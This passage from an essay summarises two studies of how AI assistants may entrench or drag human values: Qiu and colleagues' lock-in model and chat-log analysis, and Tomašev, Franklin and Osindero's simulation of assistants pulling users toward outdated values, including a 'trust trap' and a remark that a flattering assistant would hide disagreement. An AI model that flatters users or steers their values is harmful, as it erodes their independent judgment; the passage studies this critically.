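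*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) begins with a mathematical model in which a group of users and an AI all try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each user keeps collecting new evidence about it. The AI bases its estimate partly on the users' estimates, then reports it back to them. The users treat this as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they said earlier. They become more confident, the AI learns from their greater confidence, and the cycle continues.

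In Qiu and colleagues' model, the outcome depends on how much the users and the AI trust one another. The measure is the number of users, multiplied by the weight the AI gives each user's opinion and the weight each user gives the AI's. If this product is below 1, everyone eventually finds the right answer, but if it is above 1, the group becomes certain of a wrong one, however much new evidence arrives. With 100 users, the product exceeds 1 when both weights are just above 0.1. In all 15 simulated runs with a product of 1.1, the group settled on a wrong answer. Qiu and colleagues note that people may give less weight to each opinion as a group grows, and that an AI may have sources of knowledge other than its users.

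In this model, an adviser that never learned from its users would be safer than one that did, because its confidence would not grow and the users' own evidence would eventually outweigh its advice. This is a reason to favour a fixed anchor, but only for questions that people can settle by measurement, unlike the question of whether the emulated accountant is a slave.

Qiu and colleagues then had a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, play 100 people with opinions taken from an online debating forum. The same model played an authority that read all their opinions and gave them a summary. The simulated people discussed four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations. On every topic, their opinions were varied at first but ended up clustered near one extreme. Real people might behave differently, since the researchers told the simulated people to consult the authority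 and how far to trust it.

The real-world evidence comes from conversations between about 167,000 people and versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that are now long out of date, about 840,000 conversations in all. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in the conversations, arranged them in a tree, and measured how far apart the users' concepts were. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most closely connected with morality, politics or religion. If AI and users were reinforcing each other's ideas, the variety of users' concepts should decline over time, and the trend should turn down whenever a new version trained on more recent human data replaced an old one.

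Variety in these concepts fell over the year among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downward at all three version changes with data, although the last of these results was not consistent across other measures of variety. Among the most active 1% of users, after controlling for user identity, new versions appeared to reduce variety on all six measures, but only two of the effects were statistically significant.

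Qiu and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary and say they aren't certain why the variety of concepts fell when new versions appeared. The fall also doesn't establish that anyone's values changed, because people might have asked a new version about fewer moral subjects while their beliefs stayed the same.

The other study is a simulation, with no data from real users. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind simulated 1,000 people, each with a personal AI assistant. One set of numbers represents each person's values, and another represents the values that would work best in current conditions, which keep changing. People learn from experience and copy their neighbours. Each assistant keeps a running estimate of its user's values, which is always somewhat out of date, and pulls the user towards that estimate. Tomašev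 and colleagues call the strength of this pull "alignment strength". The name is confusing, because an AI could pursue exactly the goals its designers intended without pulling its user's values in any direction.

This is close to the moving anchor described earlier, except that people are also drawn towards whatever suits current conditions. When conditions change at a steady speed *v*, users lag behind them by (*v*/*w*) × (1 + *α*/*λ*), where *w* is how fast people learn from experience, *α* is the strength of the assistant's pull, and *λ* is how fast the assistant updates its estimate. With the study's standard settings (*w* = 0.05, *λ* = 0.1) and no pull, people are 20 time steps behind. The standard pull of 0.1 doubles that to 40, and a pull of 0.5 raises it to 120.

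Users have little reason to notice. The gap between a person's values and the assistant's estimate of them is *v*/*λ*, however strong the pull is, because the two fall behind together. In the model, people stop using an assistant only if it seems not to match their values. With the standard settings and a steady change of 0.002 per step, they would rely on it 99.8% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. A flattering assistant would make it worse by hiding what little disagreement there was.

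After a very large, sudden shock in the simulation, people with weakly influential assistants recovered quickly, but people with strongly influential ones were still poorly adapted to the new conditions when the simulation ended. Assistants that updated their estimates faster did much less harm. In another version, institutions adjust to what most people currently value, so users who are slow to change also slow down the society around them. If institutions respond as fast as individuals learn, society changes half as fast as outside conditions when AI exerts no pull, and one-seventh as fast as outside conditions when the pull is 0.5.

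One variant is closer to a plan for fixing values, because the developers give every assistant the same constitution. This made distinct groups more alike, even when they had little contact. However, Tomašev and colleagues used this variant to study the loss of variety and did not examine how long the constitution's values would last. Their simulated population also has no births or deaths, so they consider the results a reasonable approximation only within a single generation.

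A more basic limit is that the model scores people by how well their values suit current conditions, so any pull towards the past counts as harm. The finding that a stronger pull is always worse follows largely from that assumption. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that conditions can change for the worse, and that attachment to older values might protect people against an erosion of human rights. As a remedy, they propose an assistant that relaxes its pull whenever its user's values lag behind current conditions. If serfdom were becoming profitable, that assistant would relax its pull first for the people who still objected to serfdom.
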